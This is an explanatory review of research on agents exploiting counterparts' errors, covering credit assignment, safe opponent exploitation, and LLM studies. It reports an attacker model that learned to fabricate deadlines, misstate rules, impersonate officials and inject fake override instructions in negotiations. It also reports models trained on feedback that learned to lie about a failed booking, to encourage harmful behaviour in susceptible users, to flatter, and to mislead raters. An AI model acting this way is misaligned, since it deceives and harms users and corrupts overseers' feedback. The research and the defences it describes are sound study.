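In a negotiation, an agent can profit from the other side's mistakes even when no one intended to reward this. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) tested how much an attacker could profit this way when it can adapt to one fixed target. The attacker was GPT-5.2, and the targets were six language models, including another copy of GPT-5.2.

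In each of five rounds, a search program wrote variations of the attacker's instructions, played each against the target and kept the four most profitable. The attacker's parameters did not change. Profit was the only measure of success, and nobody told the program which tactics to try or judged the messages. Wang and colleagues then compared the original attacker with the best one found, playing 20 games with each.

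In one game, two players bargain over 100 units. Each has a private cost of 30, so an agreement leaves a joint profit of 40. If they fail to agree, both get 0. A target that accepts less than 30 units therefore loses money and would have done better to refuse.

| Target | Attacker's profit before the search | Attacker's profit after | Target's profit after | Target's profit with defensive rules |
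|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

Before the search, the attacker and target split the profit about evenly. Afterwards, all six targets lost money on average. GPT-OSS-120B typically accepted 5 units out of 100. The attacker profited least against GPT-5.2, which seems to have refused more often but accepted equally bad deals. The two players' profits add up to 26 instead of 40, as we would expect if they reached agreement in 13 of the 20 games, and GPT-5.2 would have lost about 20 units on average in those 13.

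The other three games gave similar results. In one, two players can jointly fund a project that costs 100 and is worth 70 to each of them. After the search, the attacker contributed nothing and earned the full 70 against GPT-OSS-120B, which paid the whole 100 and so lost 30.

The attackers invented deadlines and constraints, made false claims about the rules and posed as officials whose instructions the target had to follow. Wang and colleagues stress that most of these tactics resemble hard bargaining more than the usual attacks on language models. The distinction is not that clear, because several groups of messages in their analysis consist of fake instructions telling the target to ignore its real ones. Some successful messages were ordinary negotiation, such as offering an even split, so profit alone doesn't show whether an attacker succeeded by arguing well or by lying.

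To build a defence, Wang and colleagues had each target model read its own worst games and write a short list of rules, which they added to its instructions. All six models then made a profit against the same attacker, though less than half of what an even split would have given them. As with the repairs to KataGo, success against an old attacker is weak evidence of success against a new one. Wang and colleagues report that the defended models mostly withstood a new search for attacks, but that some needed further rounds of defence.

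These experiments show which tactics selection for profit produces in simple games with at most ten turns. They don't show whether reinforcement learning on a model's parameters would produce the same tactics, or whether a model trained that way would use them outside the games.

### When the counterpart is a person

Many language models learn from human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the language model is trained to get high predicted ratings. Developers can also train models on reactions from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up. In both cases, when a person mistakenly approves a bad answer, the model benefits.

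#### Users who can be misled

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied an extreme case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training, on approval from users simulated by other language models.

In one scenario, the model tries to book a trip for a user, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to react badly when told about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another scenario, users wanted approval for harmful behaviour, such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage them.

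The model learned to do this selectively, even when only 2% of the users in the second scenario were easily influenced. It recognised them from their background information and gave the others appropriate advice. A toy calculation shows why. Suppose the 2% reward harmful encouragement with +1 and honest advice with −1, and everyone else does the opposite. Always giving honest advice earns 0.96 on average, always encouraging harm earns −0.96, and adapting to the user earns 1. Adapting therefore adds only 0.04 to the average reward for honest advice, but it raises the reward by 2 each time the model recognises a susceptible user.

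Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The experiments show that training can produce this behaviour when users reward it, but not how often real users would. Williams and colleagues chose scenarios where they expected trouble, and they acknowledge that one scenario, in which users enjoy a harmful choice and then rate the model more highly, is unrealistic.

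#### What happened with real users

Training on real users' reactions has produced milder problems of the same kind. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to attract "Love" reactions in a working product. Affectionate goodbyes had often received such reactions, so the model used them more. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with moderate training and to 2.8% with more aggressive training, which also led the model to sometimes repeat the word within a response.

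*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in production, helps explain this. Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people tend to exchange thanks and compliments. They also tend to rate the final answer rather than the clarifying question that led to it. Much of the error comes from credit assignment, because a reward model given only the position of the thumbs-up credits the closing pleasantries for the help that came before. The users may well be right to like these conversations.

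After a failed experiment, *CharacterFlywheel* stopped using predicted user reactions directly as a reward for reinforcement learning and now uses them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several kinds of user behaviour over different periods instead of a single positive reaction. Developers can then see which behaviour the model has learned to exploit and penalise the model for it.

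#### Raters who miss errors

Paid raters usually follow instructions and have less personal stake in the answer, but they can still miss errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) gave people a limited time, typically 3 to 10 minutes, to judge computer programs and answers to questions about a long story. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted their wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the story questions and 18.3% for the programs. The paper also reports that the trained models wrote less readable code, which could pass all of an evaluator's tests and still be partly wrong.

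In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems with the story experiment. The training software cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded convincing. When they reran the original setup, the model chose the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time.

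They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. The model could now earn a high reward by being right, and its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of falling slightly as before.

The missing text can't fully explain why accuracy fell as the reward rose. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories short again but kept the newer model and the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They did not find out what else in the original setup contributed to the decline. They also reran only one of the two versions of the story experiment and did not repeat the tests with people. The programming results still stand, but they are less certain because the software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

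Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they argue that the original experiments provide little evidence of how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes research in which sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, increased during RLHF because the reward model had learned that raters favour agreement. It adds that larger models can be more sycophantic because they are better at working out what a user believes.

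## How can training separate the agent's contribution from the counterpart's errors?

Mesnard and colleagues illustrate their method, counterfactual credit assignment, with a football game. Alice plays badly in a game with children she has never met, but her partner Megan is very good and scores the winning goal. An ordinary policy-gradient update would make everything Alice did more likely, including her mistakes. The usual baseline doesn't prevent this, because Alice had no reason before the game to expect such a good partner. Counterfactual credit assignment uses a baseline that includes what she knows afterwards about Megan's skill.

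### Correcting for a strong partner

Suppose Alice's team wins 90% of its games with a strong partner and 10% with a weak one, and each kind of partner is equally likely. If a win earns +1 and a loss earns −1, her average reward is 0.8 with a strong partner, −0.8 with a weak one, and 0 overall.

| Partner | Result | Share of games | Advantage, ordinary baseline | Advantage, partner-specific baseline |
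|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Win | 45% | +1 | +0.2 |
| Strong | Loss | 5% | −1 | −1.8 |
| Weak | Win | 5% | +1 | +1.8 |
| Weak | Loss | 45% | −1 | −0.2 |

The win with Megan now has an advantage of 0.2 instead of 1, so it changes Alice's policy much less. Across all games, the variance of the advantage falls from 1 to 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 1.8² = 0.36. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) shows that the variance of the policy update is proportional to the variance of the advantage, assuming for simplicity that an action's reward is unrelated to the size of its gradient. The variance of Alice's updates would then also fall by 64%.

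This matters most when Alice's own contribution is small. Suppose playing well instead of badly raises her team's chance of winning by five percentage points with either partner. With the ordinary baseline, she must play about 800 games well and 800 badly before the gap between the average rewards is twice its standard error. With the partner-specific baseline, she needs about 290 of each.

The correction applies to the whole game, so Alice's good passes and her mistakes still get the same advantage of 0.2. She needs many games to learn which were which.

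### Which later information is safe to use

Mesnard and colleagues prove that a baseline can use information from later in the episode without biasing the update, as long as that information is independent of the agent's action, given the situation in which the agent acted. The advantage is then:

advantage = G − V(x, Φ)

Here G is the return, x is the situation, Φ is the later information and V is the average return given x and Φ. If Φ is independent of the action, learning Φ doesn't change the probability that the agent took any given action, so the baseline's effects on the different actions cancel, as they do for an ordinary baseline. By the theorem, the average squared advantage is also no larger than with an ordinary baseline that uses only x.

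Megan's ability meets the condition because it was fixed before the game began, although Alice discovered it only later. Anything already settled when the agent acts meets the condition, even if the agent can't see it. Examples include the opponent's cards and the player's seat, which *GameSmith* uses in its baseline, and a teammate's simultaneous action, which COMA holds fixed.

A baseline that accounts for events after the action needs more care. It can safely account for an unprovoked mistake, because the mistake doesn't depend on the learner's action. In an earlier example, the opponent threw away 90% of games at random, and it took about 950 games per move to tell two moves apart. A baseline that accounts for which games the opponent threw away gives those games an advantage of 0, which reduces the number needed to about 500 per move.

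Better credit assignment can't reduce the number of games needed much further. The opponent threw away all but about 50 of those 500 games, and the learner needed 48 games per move even when the opponent threw none away. The baseline removes the noise that the thrown games add, but the learner still gets little information from games it would have won anyway.

### When the agent provoked the mistake

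Suppose Alice's good passes help Megan score. If the baseline depended on how many goals Megan scored, it would rise when Alice passed well and take away credit that Alice deserved. The same problem arises when an agent provokes an opponent's mistake.

For example, a learner attacks or makes a quiet move, each half the time. The opponent blunders after 60% of attacks and 20% of quiet moves. The learner wins (+1) if the opponent blunders and loses (−1) otherwise. Attacking returns 0.2 on average and the quiet move returns −0.6, so the learner should attack. But a baseline that includes whether the opponent blundered predicts every result perfectly, so every advantage is 0 and the learner learns nothing. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to "learned helplessness", because the learner treats a result it influenced as pure chance.

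Their more general theorem allows any later information but multiplies the baseline by a correction:

π(a | x) / P(a | x, Φ)

The numerator is the probability the policy assigned to the action beforehand. The denominator is the probability that the agent had taken that action, given what happened later. In the example, 75% of blunders follow an attack, so after a blunder the baseline is 1 × 0.5/0.75 ≈ 0.67 for an attack and 1 × 0.5/0.25 = 2 for a quiet move.

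| Learner's move | Opponent blunders | Share of games | Advantage, ordinary baseline | Advantage, baseline using the blunder | Advantage, corrected baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Yes | 30% | +1.2 | 0 | +0.33 |
| Attack | No | 20% | −0.8 | 0 | +0.50 |
| Quiet | Yes | 10% | +1.2 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Quiet | No | 40% | −0.8 | 0 | −0.25 |

The corrected values correctly average +0.4 for attacking and −0.4 for the quiet move, although the individual values look odd because a failed attack gets more credit than a successful one.

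The correction can also add more noise than it removes. If only 1% of quiet moves led to a blunder, a quiet move that did lead to one would have an advantage of −29.5. The average squared advantage would be about 4.6, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary baseline. If quiet moves never led to blunders, the theorem would not apply, because the correction would divide by zero. The learner also has to estimate the probability in the denominator from data, and errors in that estimate bias the update.

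### Training a network to recognise luck

In their experiments, Mesnard and colleagues avoid the correction by training a network to find information that is independent of the action. The network summarises the whole episode, and the baseline uses this summary to predict the return. Another network tries to predict the agent's action from the summary. Training rewards summaries that help predict the return and penalises those that help predict the action, so that ideally the summary contains only the luck.

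They tested the method in a game with three rooms. The agent can pick up a key in the first room, collect ten apples in the second and open a door in the third, which earns 1 if it has the key. In the harder version, the apples in an episode are either all worth 10 or all worth 1. An agent that collects them all but never takes the key therefore earns either 100 or 10, for an average of 55.

| Episode | Advantage, ordinary baseline | Advantage, hindsight baseline |
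|---|---|---|
| Takes the key and opens the door, valuable apples | +46 | +1 |
| Does neither, valuable apples | +45 | 0 |
| Takes the key and opens the door, cheap apples | −44 | +1 |
| Does neither, cheap apples | −45 | 0 |

With the ordinary baseline, the value of the apples makes the value of the key hard to detect. An ordinary learner needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door, while the new method solved the task quickly and consistently. Both methods solved the task when every apple was worth 1.

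In another test, the agent had to complete up to six interleaved tasks, some with much larger rewards than others. With the new method, it mastered all of them in under 500 million steps, while the ordinary learner still couldn't do the low-reward tasks after 2 billion.

The luck in these tests comes from the environment. In the test most like Alice's game, several agents each try to match their own target number and all share the total reward, so the other agents' choices add noise to each agent's reward. Agents trained in the ordinary way did worse as the group grew. Those trained with the new method learned faster and did better, though they never reached the best policy.

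A single-agent version shows what happens when the summary isn't fully independent of the action. The new method did much better than the ordinary one when the reward contained a lot of random noise. It did worse when there was very little noise than when there was more, because the summary still revealed something about the action and the baseline removed some of the credit the agent had earned. Reducing the penalty for revealing the action made the results much worse. None of these experiments had an opponent that the agent could provoke into a mistake, which would be a harder test of whether the network can separate luck from influence.

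### Critics with access to the opponent's side

If researchers already know which information is safe, they can give it to the critic directly. The critic is needed only during training, so it can use information that the policy never receives. AlphaStar's critic, for example, had access to the opponent's private observations. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proves that adding other agents' actions to a baseline never raises the lowest variance it can achieve, provided those actions are independent of the learner's.

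Language-model agents can be trained in a similar way. Zhang describes SWEET-RL, whose critic has access to the correct answer and the rest of the episode. But the model learns to act using only the information it will have when people use it.

Even a perfect estimate of each position's value leaves some noise, because players choose later moves at random. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) illustrates this with matching pennies. Each player chooses heads or tails, and the first player wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't. If the second player chooses at random, the first player's choice doesn't affect its average payoff. Yet the usual estimate of that choice's advantage is +1 or −1, depending on what the second player chose.

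The Q-boosting estimator uses a critic that gives a value to each action as well as to each position. The estimator can then subtract the effect of the later actions that players happened to choose. With a perfect critic, the advantage in matching pennies is exactly 0.

The method also handles provoked mistakes well. In the example with the attack and the quiet move, a perfect critic would give every attack an advantage of +0.4 and every quiet move −0.4, whether or not the opponent then blundered. The learner gets credit for raising the chance of a blunder from 20% to 60%, but no extra credit when the blunder occurs.

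Any real critic makes errors, but Fan and Farina prove that one version of their estimator stays unbiased regardless, and that it is more accurate than the usual estimator if the critic is good enough. In medium-sized games where they could calculate exploitability exactly, their training method lowered it by more than 15% compared with well-tuned alternatives. With the same training budget, it also beat PerfectDou, previously the strongest program for the Chinese card game Dou Dizhu. The training opponents were copies of the learner, so the results show that removing noise helps in self-play but not how the method would work with a weak, fixed opponent.

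#### Measuring before or after the reply

Researchers can also estimate a position's value before and after each step and credit the learner with the difference. This leaves out the opponent's luck only if the second estimate is made before the opponent replies. In the same example, the position is worth −0.2 before the learner moves and +0.2 immediately after an attack, a gain of 0.4. After the opponent replies, it is worth +1 or −1, so the apparent gain is +1.2 or −0.8.

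For language models that work in turns, Zhang's survey includes Turn-PPO, which treats a model's message and the response to it as a single step. The value after that step therefore already includes the effect of the counterpart's reply. AgentPRM, another method in the survey, trains a critic to estimate the value of each step without rerunning the rest of the task. It needed about an eighth as much data as a method that relied on reruns, but its estimates are only as accurate as the critic.

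### Replaying an episode with different actions

Replaying an episode can show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) keep random events the same in the replay where possible. In one illustration, an agent earns 100 if a coin lands heads, plus 1 if it chooses the better of two actions. The coin almost completely hides the effect of the action. But if the episode is replayed with the same coin toss and the other action, the two results always differ by 1.

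The method replaces different combinations of the agent's actions and divides the credit among the individual actions using Shapley values, which earlier sections applied to members of a team. The average policy update is the same as in REINFORCE, so the method helps by making updates less noisy.

#### Skill and luck

Li and colleagues tested the method on a task with 100 steps. The first action leads either to a skill branch, where the final action decides whether the agent earns 1 or 0, or to a luck branch, where a coin toss decides. The actions in between don't affect the reward. The best policy is to choose the skill branch and then the right final action, which earns 1, compared with an average of 0.5 on the luck branch.

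An untrained agent gets the final action right half the time, so at first both branches earn 0.5 on average. The skill branch becomes better only as the agent learns the final action. Agents trained with methods that are slow to connect that action with the reward therefore tend to end up choosing the luck branch.

Without added noise, several existing methods did as well as the new one or better. Hindsight credit assignment, an older method that estimates how much more likely an action looks once the final state is known, failed. Both branches end with the same observation, so the final state doesn't reveal which branch the agent chose.

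Li and colleagues then added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the rewards. The new method now did better than all the other methods, whose results got worse, and PPO and REINFORCE failed. The other methods included Mesnard and colleagues', which had worked well despite noise in its own experiments. The amount of training may explain the difference, because runs here lasted at most 3,000 episodes, or about 300,000 steps, while learning to recognise luck took up to hundreds of millions of steps in the earlier experiments.

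In another task, only the first of 100 actions mattered and the noise had a standard deviation of 10. The new method succeeded in every run, compared with about 58% of runs for REINFORCE and 5% for PPO. Each episode required one replay, which doubled the simulation, but the method needed about a quarter as many episodes as PPO.

#### Replays with an opponent

These tasks have no opponent, and the method would probably remove less noise in a game. It can reuse a recorded random event only while the replay matches the original episode, and it draws new events once they diverge. In chess, changing one move usually leads to positions that never occurred in the original game, so the opponent's later choices would all be new. Drawing new choices is right for provoked mistakes, because the opponent now faces different positions. But an opponent that blunders at random might do so in one version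 and not the other, which would add noise to the comparison.

Like difference rewards, these replays require a simulator. For language models, Zhang proves that comparing replays gives an unbiased estimate of an action's effect if both start from exactly the same state and then follow the same rules. Giving the model the same transcript may not be enough, because a tool, user or opponent can have a state that the transcript doesn't show.

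A record without replays may not even show which action is better. Suppose an agent has attacked every careless opponent, defended against every careful one, and won every game, but the record doesn't show which opponents were careless. Attacking might beat everyone while defending works only against careful opponents, or defending might beat everyone while attacking works only against careless ones. The record would be the same in both cases, so no method could tell from it which action is better on average.

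Some methods, such as HCAPO (2026), use a language model to estimate, after the episode, what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Zhang points out that the answer depends on the model's assumptions, and that knowing the outcome doesn't show whether the agent caused it. Researchers would need to check such estimates against real replays.

### Assigning responsibility in a competition

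*MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition in which 76 teams entered language-model agents in four text games. A game could end early because a player made an illegal move, giving the other side a win it had done little to earn. One team, In2AI, tried to account for this in training. Its system had four parts:

- An action checker ended the game when a player broke a rule and recorded what had gone wrong.
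- A second program worked out who was responsible for the early ending and replaced simple wins and losses with more detailed rewards, such as the share of rounds won.
- A filter removed steps that had no result to learn from, but kept the illegal moves themselves and penalised them.
- A final program passed rewards back to the earlier actions that had led to each result.

In the word game Codenames, for example, one player gives a clue and a teammate guesses which words it refers to. If the teammate's reply is unreadable, there are no guesses to judge the clue by, so the filter removes the clue from training and the player who gave it receives no reward or penalty.

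Filtering out unreadable replies is safe if they are equally likely after any clue. If confusing clues make unreadable replies more likely, the filter hides failures that the clues helped cause. The same condition applies to a hindsight baseline, because researchers can ignore a later event without bias only if the agent's action didn't affect it.

The last step also brought back some of the original problem. It gave full credit to actions in games the agent won, whatever their immediate results, and less credit to the same actions in games it lost. The team wanted to avoid punishing moves that looked poor but belonged to a winning strategy. But if the agent won because an opponent blundered, its own poor moves also got full credit.

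In2AI trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and won both divisions of the three-game track. In the division without a size limit, it finished ahead of agents based on GPT-5. *MINDGAMES* credits the overall design more than any single part and reports no results for a version trained without the responsibility rules, so the contribution of those rules is unknown.

### Accurate credit against the wrong opponents

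All these methods help a learner find the best policy against its training opponents with less data, but they don't make that policy better against anyone else. The earlier trap earned 0.4 on average against weak opponents but lost about 0.43 against strong ones, while a sound move earned 0. If the learner trains against weak opponents and chooses each move half the time, a perfect critic gives every trap an advantage of +0.2, including those that fail. The learner will then adopt the trap sooner than it would with noisy credit, even if it will later face strong opponents.

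Changing the opponents changes what the learner should do. If half are weak and half are strong, the trap earns about −0.01 on average, so the sound move is slightly better. Similarly, training against Pommerman players that never laid bombs removed the easy wins instead of correcting the credit for them.

Credit assignment and the choice of opponents therefore need separate solutions. *MINDGAMES* reports that many of the trained agents seemed to exploit the particular opponents they had met. One team's agents, for example, learned to counter specific ways of dividing troops in the game Colonel Blotto. In2AI first trained its agent against one language model, which was variously instructed to play aggressively, cooperatively or unpredictably. It then added four stronger models and kept the earlier opponents so that the agent would still practise against players of different strengths.

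## Can an agent profit from mistakes without depending on them?

A best response earns the most from a weak opponent but depends on that opponent staying weak, while equilibrium play is safe but may earn nothing extra. Some policies between these two are also useful.

For example, an agent that plays rock two thirds of the time and scissors one third earns about 0.27 per round against the scissors-heavy program, two thirds of what "always rock" would earn. Its exploitability is 0.33, a third that of "always rock". Limiting exploitability limits how much the agent can lose if its opponent stops making mistakes.

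### Judging each move by the best reply

One approach is to ignore the opponent's mistakes while learning. Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) does this by changing one step of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward, Q(s, a), from taking action a in situation s. Ordinary Q-learning treats the opponent as part of the environment, so its estimates reflect how the opponent happened to reply in training.

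Littman's method, minimax-Q, keeps a separate estimate for each combination of the agent's action a and the opponent's action o. After a step with reward r that leads to situation s′, it makes this update:

Q(s, a, o) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a, o) + α · (r + γ · V(s′))

Here α is the step size and γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a situation assumes that the opponent will choose the action that is worst for the agent:

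V(s) = max over π of [ min over o of Σₐ π(a) · Q(s, a, o) ]

The earlier trap gives +1 if the opponent falls for it and −0.5 if not, while a sound move gives 0. Against opponents who fall for it 60% of the time, ordinary Q-learning values the trap at 0.4 and chooses it. Minimax-Q learns both results but values the trap at its worst result, −0.5, so it chooses the sound move however often the trap succeeds.

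The opponent still has to find the right reply occasionally during training. Littman set every estimate to 1 at the start, the same as the reward for a goal. If no opponent ever finds the reply that avoids the trap, the estimate for that reply stays at 1 and the trap continues to look good.

Littman tested the method in a simple version of soccer on a 4-by-5 grid, with one player on each side. He trained two agents with each method for a million steps, one against a random opponent and one against another learner of the same kind. He then froze each agent and trained a challenger to beat it.

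| Agent | Wins against a random player | Wins against a hand-written player | Wins against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against a random player | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, trained against another learner | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, trained against a random player | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning, trained against another learner | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |

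The agents' results are similar in the first column, but in the last column only the minimax-Q agents won any games. This is partly because a Q-learning agent always does the same thing in the same situation, and in this game every predictable attack has a perfect defence. The zeros therefore don't measure how much the Q-learners relied on their training opponents' mistakes. The minimax-Q agents should have won half their games against any challenger, and Littman attributes the shortfall to incomplete training.

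Caution also led to fewer wins against the random player. In 100,000 steps, the Q-learner trained against that player won about 11,200 games, while the minimax-Q agent trained the same way won about 6,500. The minimax-Q agent won almost every game it finished, but it took longer to score because it played as if the opponent could defend.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

An agent could instead adapt to each opponent during play. Littman warned that a devious opponent could then lead the agent to learn a poor policy, and then exploit that policy. In 2015 Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm showed how an agent in a repeated zero-sum game can adapt and still guarantee at least the value of the game on average.

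Their method relies on gifts. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines a gift as an opponent's strategy that is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy the agent could play. By playing that equilibrium strategy, the agent earns more than the value of the game without risk.

Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move does equally well against an agent that chooses each move a third of the time. If the opponent also has a fourth move that loses 1 unit to everything, the value of the game is still 0. But whenever the opponent plays that move, the agent gets 1 unit more than the value of the game.

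The agent keeps a running balance, k, which starts at 0. After each round it makes this update:

k ← k + (average payoff of the agent's policy against the opponent's move) − (value of the game)

The agent may use only policies whose exploitability is at most k. At first it has to choose each move with probability one third, but after one gift it can risk guessing its opponent's next move.

| Round | Agent's policy | Opponent's move | Policy's average payoff | Balance afterwards |
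|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One third each | Rock | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | One third each | The losing move | +1 | 1 |
| 3, if the guess is right | Always rock | Scissors | +1 | 2 |
| 3, if the guess is wrong | Always rock | Paper | −1 | 0 |

The balance cannot fall below zero because the agent never risks more than it has. When the game's value is 0, the balance equals the sum of the policies' average payoffs so far, so the agent's expected total is at least zero whatever the opponent does. Its actual total may still be negative through bad luck.

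The balance has to use average payoffs because actual winnings include luck. Suppose an agent chooses each move a third of the time and happens to beat the opponent's scissors with rock. It has won 1, but its policy averages 0 against scissors, so the opponent has given nothing away. Now suppose the agent risks any such win by always playing rock in the next round, and plays safely after a tie or a loss. It would win the first round a third of the time, and an opponent that expected rock would then win the 1 back. The agent's average total over the two rounds would be 0 + 1/3 × (−1) = −1/3, which breaks the guarantee.

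In poker, an agent sees at most what its opponent did with the cards the opponent held. Jeary and Turrini's calculation assumes the opponent would have played a best response in every situation the hand did not reach. The calculation may miss some gifts, but it keeps the agent from risking gifts it never received.

The original method needs an exact equilibrium, but researchers have only approximate equilibria for large games. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure gifts relative to the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting strategy rather than the value of the game. Merely failing to punish a flaw in that strategy then counts as a gift from the opponent. The agent still does no worse than its starting strategy's worst case, but that worst case may be below the value of the game.

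#### Accepting a small, fixed loss

An agent that insists on an expected loss of zero can't profit from the scissors-heavy program, because playing safely against it earns nothing the agent could then risk. It has to accept the risk of a small loss. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) prove in *Best of Both Worlds* that an agent can keep its expected loss over a match below a constant, however long the match, while its winnings from a weak, non-adaptive opponent grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

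The algorithm mostly plays the equilibrium strategy but gives a tiny weight to a second strategy that learns from the results. If the equilibrium strategy appears to be missing large winnings, the algorithm doubles that weight and restarts the learning. In rock-paper-scissors, the theorem guarantees an expected loss of at most 2 points.

By a rough calculation from the bounds in the proof, an agent would need to play a few hundred thousand rounds against the scissors-heavy program to guarantee a positive expected total, although it might get there much sooner in practice. The full result also requires an equilibrium strategy that uses every available action. If the strategy leaves some out, the agent can still limit its loss but may not profit from mistakes that only those actions can exploit.

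### Allowing for a wrong model of the opponent

An agent that has a model of its opponent must decide how far to trust the model. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) gives several reasons the model could be wrong. The agent may have seen too few games, the opponent may have changed its play, or the opponent may have played badly on purpose to invite a response it can exploit.

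Restricted Nash response, which Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling introduced in 2007, allows for these possibilities. The agent assumes that its opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays as well as possible, knowing how the agent responds to the model. Milec and colleagues describe this as a larger game containing two copies of the original. Chance chooses between a copy where the opponent has to follow the model and one where it can do anything, and the agent doesn't know which copy it is in. The agent's equilibrium strategy for the larger game is the restricted Nash response.

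For the scissors-heavy program, the agent's average payoff in the larger game is:

p × (winnings from the program) − (1 − p) × exploitability

Maximizing this gives three different policies, depending on p.

| Probability that the opponent follows the model | Agent's policy | Winnings from the program | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 56% | One third each | 0 | 0 |
| 56% to 83% | Two thirds rock, one third scissors | 0.27 | 0.33 |
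| Above 83% | Always rock | 0.40 | 1 |

Each policy in the table earns as much from the program as any policy with the same exploitability could. Larger games offer many more intermediate policies between safety and full exploitation. Ganzfried and Sun report that p is typically 0.95 or 0.99 in poker, which gives up little of the winnings from the modelled opponent and makes the agent much less exploitable than a full best response.

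They also argue that preparing for a perfect opponent can be too cautious. If the agent is fairly confident in its model, it may make more sense to prepare for opponents that differ only slightly from the model, and even a full best response does only slightly worse against those. If each of the program's three probabilities were wrong by less than 0.05, the average payoff of "always rock" would change by at most 0.15, by their bound, so it would still earn at least 0.25. Preparing for a perfect opponent matters most if the opponent is deceptive or the model is badly wrong.

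### Checking a strategy before playing it

Choosing p does not directly set a limit on exploitability. The same p might produce a safe strategy against one model and a risky one against another. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, add a check that does set a limit. Their agent begins with an equilibrium strategy and reconsiders it at set points during a match:

1. It counts how often the opponent takes each action in each of several types of situation. It treats a frequency as a weakness only if the whole confidence interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency.
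2. It builds a cautious model of the opponent, using the end of each interval nearest to equilibrium play.
3. It calculates a restricted response to that model for some value of p.
4. It calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against the new strategy. If this exceeds a fixed budget, the agent rejects the strategy and falls back on a lower p.

The last step doesn't use the model of the opponent. A wrong model can therefore make the agent miss winnings, but it can't raise the expected loss above the budget by more than a small numerical error.

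The main tests used Leduc hold'em, a small form of poker, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. Half of the 24 opponents made one or two obvious blunders, and the other half deviated slightly from equilibrium in many situations. Matches lasted 800 hands. The table shows the average gain over equilibrium play in the last fifth of each match.

| Method | Gain per hand | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
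|---|---|---|---|
| Best response, with the opponent's strategy known | 1.169 | 24 of 24 | 6.11 |
| Equilibrium play until winnings confirm a weakness, then a best response | 0.034 | 11 of 24 | Not certified |
| Half best response to the model, half equilibrium | 0.227 | 13 of 24 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 of 24 | 0.143 |
| Restricted response with the budget check | 0.209 | 13 of 24 | 0.150 |

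Li and Huang emphasize that their method gained 6.2 times as much as the one that waited for confirmed winnings. But the waiting method rarely acted, and a fixed p of 0.5 did almost as well as theirs. The check matters more for safety than for gains. In a smaller test with six opponents, exploitability reached 0.248 with p fixed at 0.7, well over the budget, and nothing in the fixed-p method would have prevented it.

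The half-and-half method gained slightly more, but its exploitability was 2.04. Rock-paper-scissors shows why this kind of mixing is inefficient. An agent choosing at random between "always rock" and equilibrium play would have to use "always rock" two thirds of the time to earn 0.27 from the scissors-heavy program. Its exploitability would then be 0.67, twice that of the rock-and-scissors policy, which earns the same amount.

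Li and Huang also tested the deception that Littman had warned about. One opponent showed a clear weakness, then switched to a best response once the agent had adapted. The agent lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand over the match, compared with 1.25 for the same system without a budget. Across this and two other tests in each of three small games, all 36,000 hands stayed within the calculated limits. Because the limits follow from the exact calculation, this mainly confirms that the program worked as intended.

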